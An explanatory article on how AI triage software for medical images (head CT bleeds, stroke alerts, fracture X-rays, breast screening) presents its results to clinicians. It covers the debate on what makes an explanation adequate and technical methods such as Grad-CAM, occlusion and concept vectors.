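# Explaining AI Triage of Medical Images to Clinicians

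## What AI triage does and what the clinician sees

AI triage is software that analyses a medical image to set its priority, alert someone to it, or decide how much reading it gets. Hospitals use it on head CT scans, bone X-rays and mammograms, among other images. The software usually leaves the diagnosis to a person. It recommends a step, such as reading a scan next, calling the stroke specialist or using only one reader, and a clinician acts on the recommendation, often before anyone has examined the image properly. In the 2024 census of the Royal College of Radiologists, the professional body for British radiologists, 69% of radiology departments reported using AI tools of some kind.

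Most triage products use deep learning, in which a neural network learns from labelled examples which image patterns are associated with a finding. Nobody writes these patterns down as rules, so the product gives no reason for its recommendation unless the designers add one. An explanation is anything added to the recommendation that is meant to help the clinician understand or check it.

### One head CT, from scanner to report

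A patient comes to an emergency department after a fall, and the doctor orders a head CT to check for bleeding inside the skull. A CT is an X-ray scan that a computer assembles into a stack of cross-sections. The scanner sends the images to the hospital's image archive, known as the PACS. The examination then joins the worklist, the queue from which radiologists take their next study, and without AI it waits there for its turn.

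With BriefCase, a product of the Israeli company Aidoc, a copy of the scan also takes a second path. Innolitics' *K221240 · Aidoc Medical, Ltd.* (2022) republishes the details from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether such software can be sold. A hospital server collects the copy, removes the patient's identity and sends the images to the cloud, where the algorithm looks for signs of bleeding. If it finds them, a notification appears in an application on the radiologist's desktop. In Aidoc's test, the whole process took 33.5 seconds on average.

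The network gives each study a score, and the software flags the study as a suspected positive if the score is above a cut-off set by the manufacturer. The FDA (2023) published the figures for several cut-offs when it cleared a similar product, Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage Trauma. On thin-slice scans, the software caught 91.4% of subdural and epidural haematomas (blood collecting between the brain and the skull) at a cut-off of 0.060, and correctly left 86.7% of the scans without one unflagged. At a cut-off of 0.136, it caught only 86.5% of the haematomas but correctly left 96.9% of the scans without one unflagged. The worklist doesn't show which cut-off was chosen, and a scan that barely exceeded it looks the same there as one that scored far above it.

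A radiologist sees a BriefCase notification as one line in a feed. Hovering over it brings up a small grey preview with the caption "not for diagnostic use" and no mark on the suspected bleed. To check the flag, the radiologist reads the original images in the PACS, then writes the report. Scans without a flag keep their place in the queue, and a radiologist reads those too.

British hospitals may order the steps differently. In a consultation draft from the Royal College of Radiologists, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, the AI analysis starts when the radiographer enters "exam completed". The study moves to the reporting worklist only after the analysis finishes, with a label such as "haemorrhage" that radiologists can sort by. The US products run alongside the ordinary reading, so a quick radiologist may read the scan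 before the AI has finished. A radiologist who sees the AI's finding before looking at the scan can no longer form an independent view, and the College warns of anchoring bias, the pull of a first impression on later judgement. It wants trainees to be able to switch off the AI's marks for their first look. It also keeps a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews the AI's output before it affects the patient, and leaves legal responsibility for the reading with the radiologist.

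### Four uses

In the head CT example above, the software reorders a worklist. Annalise Enterprise does the same, and under its FDA clearance it may raise a study's priority but never lower it. A newer version, which the FDA (2026) cleared in March, flags suspected infarcts, areas of brain that have died from lack of blood. When software reorders a worklist, the flagged scan goes to someone trained to interpret it, who would otherwise have read it later.

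Other products alert a specialist who would not yet have been involved. The first was ContaCT, which Viz.ai now sells as Viz LVO, according to Innolitics. It checks for a large vessel occlusion, a blockage in one of the main arteries of the brain. Doctors can often remove or dissolve the clot, and the sooner they do, the more brain they save. Usually, a radiologist reads the CT angiogram, a scan with dye in the blood vessels, and then phones a neurovascular specialist. When the FDA permitted ContaCT, it explained that the product texts the specialist while the first-line provider is still reviewing the images.

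According to the FDA's decision summary, Innolitics' *DEN170073 · Viz.Al, Inc.* (2018), the software traces the large arteries, measures how far the dye-filled stretch extends, and sends an alert if the length is below a fixed threshold of 60 millimetres. Viz.ai tested it on 300 scans, about half of them with a blockage. It flagged 87.8% of the blockages and sent no alert for 89.6% of the other scans. For 44 of the blockages it flagged, the radiologist's report also recorded when the specialist was called. The call came an average of 58.7 minutes after the scan, compared with 7.3 minutes for the software's alert. Only 85 of the 300 reports gave such a time, so the 44 may not be typical, though the FDA judged the gap too wide for that to explain. The study measured time to notification, not whether patients were treated sooner.

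The reason for a ContaCT alert would fit in one sentence, such as "the dye in this artery stops short," but the algorithm gives the specialist no diagnostic information beyond the alert itself.

A third kind of software advises frontline clinicians who must act before an expert has reported on the image. In urgent care, a nurse or doctor looks at an X-ray of a sore wrist and decides whether to treat a fracture or send the patient home. A radiologist or specially trained radiographer should check the image before the patient leaves, but this can be delayed by days or weeks, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) from NICE, which advises the National Health Service on treatments and technology. NICE cites estimates that clinicians miss a fracture, or find it late, in around 3% to 10% of cases. It has allowed four products (BoneView,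 RBfracture, Rayvolve and TechCare Alert) to be used while their makers collect evidence for two years. This is triage only in a loose sense, because the advice bears directly on treatment, but it also helps determine who goes home and who goes on to a fracture clinic. Because the clinicians who receive the advice have the least training to check it, NICE is concerned that they will rely on it even when it is wrong, and suggests that they read the X-ray before looking at the software's result.

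The last use cuts the amount of reading. Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although the great majority of women screened have no cancer. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that this cut the number of readings by 44.2% across some 106,000 women, and that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software against 5.0 without. The main worry when fewer people look is that more cancers will surface between screening rounds. The final results, in *Interval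 cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), show that the rate of these cancers was no worse, at 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software against 1.76 without.

A bolder version of triage would have the AI read first and pass only high-risk examinations to a radiologist. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of past examinations in which this approach would have reduced human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Clinicians would not see the images of women in the low-risk group, so they would not see an explanation of the AI's result either.

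### What appears on the screen

The simplest output is a flag alone. Annalise Enterprise moves a study up the list without showing anything on the image, and Innolitics lists another head CT product that gives a yes-or-no flag and no preview. Other products add some text. According to Innolitics, one Aidoc pop-up shows the patient's name, the examination number and the suspected condition. This is much better than just "urgent" because the radiologist knows what to look for, though not where.

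Next, ContaCT's phone application lets the specialist scroll through a compressed preview of the scan. The preview is enough for a first impression, but the specialist must still use a diagnostic workstation before making decisions about care. It also doesn't show which part of the scan influenced the AI's result.

An annotation is a box, an outline or a marked slice that shows where the suspected finding lies. US rules bar triage software from marking the image, so American examples come from related categories of software. Brainomix 360 Hyperdensity, which the FDA (2026) cleared in June as image-processing software, outlines unusually dense areas on each slice of a head CT and prints their volume beside them. The outlines are coloured only to distinguish one area from another.

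A heat map, by contrast, is an overlay computed from the model, with colours showing which regions of the image most influenced the output. It can look much like an outline on the screen. An outline indicates that there is something dense at that spot in the brain, which a radiologist can check by looking at the scan. Looking at the scan doesn't establish whether the regions highlighted in a heat map are the ones that most influenced the model.

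AI output can also be a score or written text. In MASAI, the radiologists saw the risk score of every examination, both in the worklist and beside the image. For scores of 8 and above, they could also call up marks on suspicious areas after first reading the images without them. They were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The trial tested the score, marks and routing together, so it cannot show which of them helped. The Royal College's draft provides for large language models that write whole reports, which a radiologist must then verify. The College also wants every AI result to come with a statement of which abnormalities the software looked for and how accurate it is on each. This statement explains the tool rather than the individual case, and clinicians can use it only if they have some grasp of what the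 accuracy figures mean.

### Time, errors and how often a flag is right

A triage recommendation becomes less useful with each minute of delay, while a diagnosis can wait for an older scan, a blood test or a colleague's opinion. The ContaCT summary cites an estimate that each minute saved before stroke treatment gives the patient an average of 4.2 more days of healthy life. By that estimate, a patient with a real blockage loses more than a week of healthy life if an explanation delays the specialist by two minutes.

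The errors also differ in their consequences. A wrong diagnosis in the final report can affect treatment for a long time. In clearing ContaCT, the FDA reasoned that if the software misses a blockage, the radiologist still reads the scan and the patient is no worse off than before, while a false alert wastes a little of the specialist's time. This argument holds as long as ordinary reading continues exactly as it would have without the software. It might not, because the FDA also lists the risks that alerts may delay the reading of other patients' scans and that a missed finding may delay care. Even software that never lowers a scan's priority makes other patients wait longer when it moves one scan to the front. Clinicians can also be misled by the absence of a flag, so the 2026 Annalise clearance cautions that it does not rule out an infarct. The FDA's reasoning does not apply to urgent care,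 where a patient with a missed fracture may be sent home, or to screening, where a scan with a low score does not get a second reader.

How often each error happens depends on three quantities. *Sensitivity* is the share of scans with the finding that the software flags. *Specificity* is the share of scans without the finding that it leaves alone. *Prevalence* is the share of all scans that contain the finding. Together they fix the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged scans that really contain it:

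positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Take 1,000 head scans and software with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 100 | 20 |
| True flags | 95 | 19 |
| Missed bleeds | 5 | 1 |
| Scans without a bleed | 900 | 980 |
| False flags | 90 | 98 |
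| Share of flags that are correct | 51% | 16% |

The two columns differ only in the patients, not the software. The share of flags that are correct falls from about half to one in six.

Aidoc reported that BriefCase had a sensitivity of 96.15%, a specificity of 94.83% and a positive predictive value of 76.64%. These figures imply that about 15% of the scans contained a bleed. In a hospital where 2% of scans contain a bleed, just over a quarter of the software's flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

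So a clinician can expect many false flags even from good software, and these take longer to deal with than true ones. The radiologist can act on a true flag once they find the bleed, but without a pointer they can only be sure a flag is false by going through the whole scan. BriefCase accepts slices from 0.625 to 5 millimetres thick, so a scan of a head about 15 centimetres tall contains 30 to 240 images. If each search takes two minutes, the 98 false flags in the right-hand column take more than three hours. If a marked slice let the radiologist see within 20 seconds that a harmless fleck of calcium had set off the software, the same flags would take about half an hour.

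The mark would only help the clinician check the flag, and the full scan would still need reading because there could be a bleed elsewhere in the head. But a clinician who sees five false flags for every true one, and can't quickly tell them apart, has good reason to start ignoring them all. This can lead to under-reliance, which means rejecting AI advice that is right.

A reason that a clinician can check quickly is therefore worth having, but most of the design remains open. It is unclear whether an adequate explanation must point to the right spot on the image, accurately describe what drove the software's output, or only report how often the software is wrong. The answer may depend on the complexity of the image, which could be a single view of a wrist or a stack of 240 slices. It may also depend on the clinician's role and setting, since the same flag might reach a radiologist at a workstation,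 a stroke specialist on a phone, or a nurse with a full waiting room and no radiologist until Monday.

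## Arguments about what makes an explanation adequate

Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about whether medical AI needs to come with explanations. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus and no trend towards one. The disagreement persists partly because the two sides often want explanations for different purposes.

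One case makes the positions easier to compare. The software flags a head CT for bleeding, but the radiologist checks every image, sees no blood and thinks the scan is normal. A fleck of calcium may have set off the flag, or the radiologist may have overlooked a thin film of blood. The product shows nothing beyond the flag to help the radiologist decide whether to sign the report, search again or call a colleague.

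### Four jobs for an explanation

Above all, the radiologist needs to check the case at hand. An explanation that helps with this gives them something to look at, such as the slice where the software flagged a possible bleed.

An explanation can also help calibrate a clinician's trust in the tool, so that their confidence in it matches how often it is right. Researchers usually measure this by outcome, counting the acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and the rejection of correct advice as under-reliance. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that nobody can apply this standard at the time of the decision. A patient who chose the best doctor in the world did not choose badly just because the result was unlucky. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate when a person follows the AI if it is more likely to be right than they are, and otherwise follows their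 own judgement. By that standard, the radiologist may have been reasonable to overrule the flag even if a bleed turns up the next day.

A radiologist may also have to justify a decision to others, such as when the patient, the referring doctor or a court asks why they dismissed a warning.

An explanation can help developers and auditors find faults in the model. *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Wang, Karaman and colleagues, 2024) describes how activation maps, a kind of heat map, showed researchers that models reading chest X-rays were relying on the markers for the left and right sides of the image. A developer can fix that fault, but a radiologist who sees such a map learns that the model's flag may be worthless and still has to find out whether the patient is ill.

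Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* similarly divides the purposes of explanation among those who build a system, those who deploy it and those who govern it. An explanation that serves one group well can be useless to another.

### Enough to use the tool safely

Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* that an explanation needs to be sufficient for doctors and patients to understand a model's clinical implications, but need not be exhaustive. They compare AI with drugs. Anaesthetists put patients to sleep for many years without knowing exactly how the drugs caused unconsciousness, and doctors prescribe common antidepressants whose precise mechanism is still unknown. This is acceptable because the doctors understand the risks and benefits.

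On this view, a doctor should almost always know where a model's training data came from and what the data left out. One algorithm distinguished melanomas from harmless moles very well, as long as it had good photographs. A doctor who knows this can disregard its result on a poor photograph, and understanding the mathematics would not change that decision. Another model gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other pneumonia patients. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have turned away some of the most vulnerable patients. To see the mistake, a doctor has to know how hospitals treated patients with asthma, which the model's formula does not show.

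How much explanation is adequate also depends on the stakes and the clinician's role. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues would accept less explanation for diagnosing nail fungus than for diagnosing a heart attack, and less when a clinician makes the final decision and the model's output is only part of a wider assessment. *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* (Gerdes, 2024) gives an example of low-stakes triage from a Danish hospital, where an unexplained algorithm scores knee osteoarthritis to sort patients whose family doctors have referred them for an MRI scan.

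These two rules conflict in the case of the flagged head CT. A missed bleed can kill, which raises the standard for an adequate explanation, but a radiologist reads the scan and makes the decision, which lowers it. The account has no obvious way to rank the two rules.

Two differences also weaken the comparison with drugs. A doctor who prescribes an antidepressant can watch whether the patient improves and change the prescription if not. The flag here also conflicts with the radiologist's own opinion of the patient, which a tablet never does. A defender could reply that general knowledge often settles a single case, as it did with the poor photograph. If this patient once had brain surgery and the training data contained no such patients, the radiologist has a good reason to discount the flag. But on an ordinary scan of an ordinary patient, general knowledge doesn't help the radiologist decide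 whether to discount it.

### Testing in place of explanation

Others would drop the demand for explanations and ask instead for proof that the tool works. Blackman and Veerapen identify the ethicist Alex John London as the figurehead of this camp. Its argument starts from the same gaps in medical knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Some plausible explanations also led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. It took a series of clinical trials to show that this theory was false. If a hospital chose the less accurate of two tools because it came with explanations, patients could die.

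Blackman and Veerapen add a mathematical version. The explainable algorithms for a task are a subset of all the algorithms that could do it, so

best accuracy among explainable algorithms ≤ best accuracy among all algorithms.

Requiring explainability can therefore never raise the best achievable accuracy, and may lower it. The inequality is true, but it compares algorithms working alone, whereas in triage a clinician acts on the result. It also doesn't apply to explanations that designers add afterwards, such as a box that a second program draws on a slice, because these don't change the first program's accuracy.

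Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give this camp a theory of knowledge they call computational reliabilism. Under this theory, doctors are justified in believing a result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if no human can follow that process. The evidence for reliability comes from tests against known answers and experimental data, checks that the results are not artefacts of the model, the record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

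They also argue that using one program to explain another doesn't solve the problem of opacity, because the explaining program is opaque too. A radiologist may find a heat map persuasive when it is meant to show which regions of the brain led to the flag, but she has no grounds for believing that it shows what happened inside the network.

This argument undermines itself, because if a good track record can justify belief in an opaque diagnostic program, it can also justify belief in an opaque explainer that someone has tested. Durán and Jongsma partly accept this. They add transparency to their signs of reliability and call it necessary, after saying that their theory does not require it. In their *Response to our reviewers*, they acknowledge that their critics' most prominent worry was whether reliabilism can be an alternative to transparency.

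Whether current explanation methods pass such tests is a factual question. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, think these methods are unlikely to produce trust or transparency, or reduce bias, in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation and warn against making explanation a condition of clinical use. A heat map of a single brain scan, for example, shows where the model found something but not whether it was a bright streak, a blurred edge or a fault in the scan, and the radiologist may assume the reason was sensible. A later review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, still finds the methods unstable and insufficiently validated in clinical use. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* grants that post hoc methods only approximate the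 model, but argues that an approximation can still give clinicians a working understanding of the system, make clinician and software more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions.

A good validation record gives the radiologist only limited grounds for trusting the flag on the head CT. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, of which 2% contain a bleed, the software is right about 901, so it is reliable in Durán and Jongsma's sense. Yet only 19 of its 117 flags are correct. The radiologist can therefore trust the software in general and doubt this flag without contradiction.

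Durán and Jongsma would not want the radiologist to obey the flag blindly, because a justified belief does not by itself justify an action. If an algorithm predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, one doctor may put safety first by giving antibiotics at once, while another may do so by waiting for symptoms, to avoid the drugs' side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of the case for reliability compelling, but see this gap between belief and action as a reason to remain afraid.

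### What clinicians and patients are owed

In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend the value of interpretability against the charge that putting it before accuracy is a "lethal prejudice". An interpretable model is one whose workings people can follow directly. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* contrasts this with explainable AI, in which a simpler function imitates an opaque model that still makes the decisions.

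One reason to value interpretability is that patients benefit from an accurate tool only if someone understands its output and acts on it sensibly. A slightly less accurate tool might therefore save more lives if clinicians used it better. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given tool does so.

Another argument concerns responsibility. According to its supporters, as described in Blackman and Veerapen's review, clinicians are liable if they follow bad advice they had no means of evaluating, but they can't justify rejecting advice that came without any reasoning to refute. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors are already responsible for their use of MRI scanners, even though they can't fully explain how the machines work.

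The comparison with MRI is imperfect because a scanner produces an image for the radiologist to interpret, while triage software produces an interpretation. Still, the radiologist with the flagged head CT can justify disagreeing with the software by saying that they went through every slice and saw no blood. A nurse looking at a wrist X-ray is in a worse position, since they may not read the image well enough to have reasons of their own.

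Patients may also want to challenge a decision. Gerdes discusses Ploug and Holm's proposal to give patients a right to contest AI diagnoses, backed by information about the data, the risk of bias, the system's performance and its role in the decision. Gerdes doubts that this would help most patients, because even a patient who knows data science may lack the medical knowledge to judge a dataset. Blackman and Veerapen think the demand often confuses unexplained AI with automated decisions, since patients can question a human who makes the decision. They also point out that patients already consent to treatment for illnesses of unknown cause.

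That answer works for the head CT, where the radiologist can show the patient the images. It works less well in a case Gerdes takes from Bjerring and Busch, in which a validated system ranks treatments for a patient with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The doctor can report the recommendation but, without a reason for it, has little to discuss with the patient.

Critics of all these demands see a double standard. Radiologists can't describe how their brains pick out a bleed, and people often make up reasons for their decisions afterward. Gerdes quotes Zerilli and colleagues, who say that standards of transparency should be matched to the stakes of a decision, "not to who or what is making it". Gerdes also considers the reply that it is fair to ask more of software because, unlike a doctor, it isn't accountable for mistakes, but notes that this could backfire, because if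 no deep network can meet the higher standard, the sensible course is to rely on testing.

If a colleague had flagged the head CT, however, the radiologist would ask where the problem was, and the colleague would scroll to a slice and point. The radiologist would not ask how the colleague's visual cortex works. A flag alone does not show where the problem is. The charge of a double standard is therefore a good answer to anyone who demands a full account of the network, but a poor one to a radiologist who asks what the software found and where. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* sets roughly this standard, saying that physicians should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to the output.

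### Explaining how the tool was tested

An institutional explanation describes the tool rather than the individual case. It covers who built the tool, which patients it was tested on, how often it errs, where it fails and who is responsible for it. A small example would be the Royal College of Radiologists' proposed statement of what the software looks for and how accurate it is. An institutional explanation requires more than validation, because the results must also reach the people who use the tool.

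Gerdes lists several formats for presenting information about AI tools. CLAIM is a 40-item checklist for research on AI in medical imaging, an "AI passport" would give each tool a standard description, and MAS-AI helps hospital managers decide whether to adopt a tool. Blackman and Veerapen also favour openness about how developers built and tested a tool, because it lets a clinician compare the patient with the people in the training data.

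With a few assumptions, such information is enough to estimate the chance that the disputed head CT shows a bleed. Suppose the radiologist misses 5% of bleeds, never mistakes a normal scan for a bleed, and makes mistakes independently of the software. In the hospital where 2% of scans contain a bleed, the radiologist misses about one of the 19 correctly flagged bleeds and rejects all 98 false flags. If the software flags a scan and the radiologist sees no bleed, the chance of a bleed is therefore about 1 in 100. In the hospital where 10% of scans contain a bleed, it is about 1 in 20. The real chances are probably lower, because the bleeds that people miss tend to be faint, and the software is likely to miss more of those too.

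Few clinicians would work out between two scans when a disputed flag justifies a second look, so the hospital has to decide. It might have a second radiologist check every disputed flag if 1 in 20 marks a real bleed, but not if only 1 in 100 does.

The number is the same for every disputed scan, however, so the radiologist cannot use it to determine whether a particular scan shows a bleed. Gerdes doubts that doctors and patients would accept treatment recommendations based on validation alone, and wants some explanation of the individual output as well. Supporters of institutional explanation could partly address this problem by reporting errors in more detail. If an audit showed that most false flags came from calcium in the same few places, the radiologist would know where to look first.

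### Making the flag cheap to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the recommendation. In their example, an AI advises that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the advice or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. NP-complete problems are similar in that finding a solution may take exponentially long, but checking one is quick.

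Advice that is easy to check can help even when it is usually wrong. In another of their examples, people sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone accepts the correct answers and works out the rest unaided, which gives an accuracy of

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82.

The pair is right 82% of the time, which is better than either alone.

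As evidence, Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three, a recommendation with a confidence score and no explanation had the same effect. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. Only one of the tasks, on treating sepsis, was medical.

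If they are right, faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. A mark on a real bleed helps the radiologist even if the network reacted to something else. A complete and faithful list of the network's weights would not help. For developers looking for faults in the model, faithfulness matters more than whether an explanation helps with a single decision.

On the disputed head CT, a marked slice would narrow the disagreement to one spot. The radiologist could look there and find either a thin line of blood they had missed or only calcium, in which case they could dismiss the mark. A mistaken mark doesn't prove that the rest of the scan is clean, but that matters less here because the radiologist has already read the rest. US rules, as noted earlier, keep such marks out of triage software.

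Fok and Weld describe two ways in which explanations that don't allow verification can fail. The software may give a credible reason for a wrong flag, such as a bright patch that looks like blood. It may also flag a scan correctly but highlight an area outside the skull, leading the radiologist to dismiss the flag even though there is a bleed elsewhere. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

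Many researchers blame over-reliance on biases in human thinking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat it as a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

cost of checking < chance that the advice is wrong × harm from following wrong advice.

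If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task from scratch, people will often just accept the AI's advice.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five experiments with 731 online participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI, usually right 80% of the time, suggested one of them. Some participants also saw a highlighted path, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The path reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, which measured 50 by 50 squares, but made no difference on small and medium ones. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance more, as did higher pay for correct answers.

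These mazes had no medical stakes, and few medical explanations reveal a mistake as plainly as a line through a wall. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, compared explanations that highlighted important features, showed similar examples, or did both. Among 274 participants, none of the three styles improved reliance compared with advice alone, and the two that included examples increased reliance on wrong advice.

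For the radiologist with the head CT, ignoring the software is easiest, so laborious checking leads to under-reliance instead. The same calculation applies, with the radiologist's own reading in place of the advice. In the hospital where 2% of scans contain a bleed, the radiologist would have to recheck about 99 disputed scans to find one missed bleed. A busy radiologist might reasonably refuse to search them all in full but agree to glance at one marked slice in each.

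A mark makes checking easy only for someone who can interpret the image. A radiologist can usually tell calcium from blood at a glance, but an emergency nurse may not be able to, and an outline around the spot could persuade the nurse that it is blood without helping them check. When the software misses a bleed, it produces no flag or mark to check.

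## How explanations are made and tested technically

Heat maps and outlines can look alike on screen, but software produces them by very different methods. Other kinds of explanation give the clinician named concepts, similar cases, written reasons or a confidence score instead of marking the image.

A heat map on a medical image is plausible if the coloured area falls where a clinician would expect, and faithful if it reflects what drove the model's output. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), by Aktas, Durak and colleagues, points out that a heat map can have either quality without the other. For example, some models have learned to recognise a pneumothorax, air trapped around a collapsed lung, by the chest drain that doctors use to treat it. For such a model, a heat map over the drain would be faithful but implausible. Aktas and colleagues are more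 worried about heat maps that are plausible but unfaithful, such as one over the trapped air, because they look exactly like good explanations on the screen.

### Heat maps from gradients

A convolutional network, a type of model often used for image analysis, passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer produces feature maps, which are grids with high values wherever a certain pattern occurs in the image. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers to more complex ones. The network then combines the last feature maps into a score for each possible answer, such as "bleed".

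The simplest heat map shows how much this score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter, which is called the gradient. The software calculates the gradient for every pixel in one backward pass through the network and colours the pixels where it is largest. These maps tend to be grainy, so researchers have developed variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as a blank image is gradually changed into the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at each step of the backward pass, which gives a crisper picture.

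Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Let y be the score for "bleed" and Aₖ(i, j) the value of feature map k in row i and column j. The weight of each feature map is its average gradient over all Z cells of the grid:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The heat map is the positive part of the weighted sum:

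L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.8. In a cell where their values are 6 and 1, the sum is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, so the cell gets a colour. Where their values are 2 and 3, the sum is 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, so the cell stays blank. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because those cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. For a triage flag, the map therefore shows which regions raised the score for a bleed and leaves out any that lowered it.

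The grid is coarse. The networks in the original paper had 14 by 14 cells, and ResNet50, which is still widely used, has 7 by 7 at its usual input size. *An explainable ResNet50-BiLSTM-attention framework with spatial token modeling and imbalance-aware learning*, for example, divides knee X-rays into 49 such cells. If a 7 by 7 grid covers a CT slice 512 pixels wide, at 0.45 millimetres per pixel, each cell is about 33 millimetres across. A thin subdural bleed, perhaps 3 millimetres thick, would take up less than a tenth of that width. The radiologist couldn't tell from the map whether the blood, the skull beside it or the brain beneath it had raised the score. A 14 by 14 grid would still have cells 16 millimetres wide. The software smooths the grid before laying it over the slice, which makes the overlay look much more detailed than the 49 numbers behind it.

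### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion tests the model's dependence on a region more directly. The software covers a small patch of the image with a plain square, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. It then moves the square and repeats. The resulting map shows which parts of the image the score depends on.

Occlusion needs 256 model runs to cover a 512-by-512-pixel slice with adjacent 32-by-32-pixel squares, while Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the two methods gave very similar maps on their example images.

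Occlusion can mislead when the evidence appears twice. If a scan shows blood in two places and either would be enough for a flag, covering one of them barely changes the score, so neither shows up on the map. Hiding everything except one patch at a time would show that each bleed is sufficient on its own. The plain square used to cover part of a brain scan is also unlike anything in the training data, and the square itself may change the score.

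Two well-known methods hide several parts at a time. LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, hides many combinations of patches and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP uses a game-theory rule for sharing a payout among players, and scores each part of the input by its average effect across different combinations.

### Boxes and outlines

Detection and segmentation networks learn from images on which experts have marked the finding. A segmentation network such as U-Net estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to the finding, and the software outlines the pixels above a cut-off. A detection network such as RetinaNet scores candidate boxes and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Both need much more expert work than a network that learns from a yes-or-no label for each scan.

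These annotations show where the finding is, which is often what the radiologist wants to know. Whether they also explain the flag depends on how the product works. If the software flags a scan only when the detector draws a box, the box is the reason for the flag. If a separate network raises the flag, it may flag a scan on which the segmentation network outlines nothing, leaving the radiologist with conflicting results from the same product.

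### Concepts, comparisons and altered images

Radiologists describe a lung nodule in terms such as "spiculated", meaning that it has spiky edges. Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, checks whether a model's output depends on such a concept. As Aktas and colleagues describe it, researchers run images with and without the concept through the network, then fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups by the network's internal values. The classifier gives a direction inside the network that represents "more spiculated". The researchers then count how often a small step in that direction raises the cancer score. If it raises the score for 80 of 100 cancers, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score describes the model's general behaviour, so it is more useful to someone choosing a product than to someone reading one scan.

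To explain a result with similar cases, the software searches a library for the images whose internal values are closest to those of the new one, and shows them with their diagnoses. The comparison is useful only if the library represents the hospital's patients. In an ordinary network, this search plays no part in the prediction. Prototype models make the comparison part of the calculation. During training they learn a set of typical image regions for each diagnosis, and they score a new image by its similarity to those regions. Aktas and colleagues caution that a careless design can produce misleading prototypes.

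A counterfactual image shows how a scan would have to differ for the model's output to change. For a mammogram scored as high-risk, the software might generate a version with a smaller, smoother lesion that the model scores as low-risk. For a flagged head CT, it might remove a bright line along the skull. The radiologist can compare the two images to see what the output depended on, provided that the generator changed nothing else and the new image still looks like a scan that could come from a real patient.

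### Written explanations and confidence scores

A vision-language model converts an image into numbers that a language model can process together with a question, then writes an answer one word at a time. If a clinician asks for its reasons, it writes them the same way, so they may be a believable story put together after the fact. Aktas and colleagues want separate checks on whether such text is clinically useful, factually correct, grounded in the image and faithful to the process that produced the prediction.

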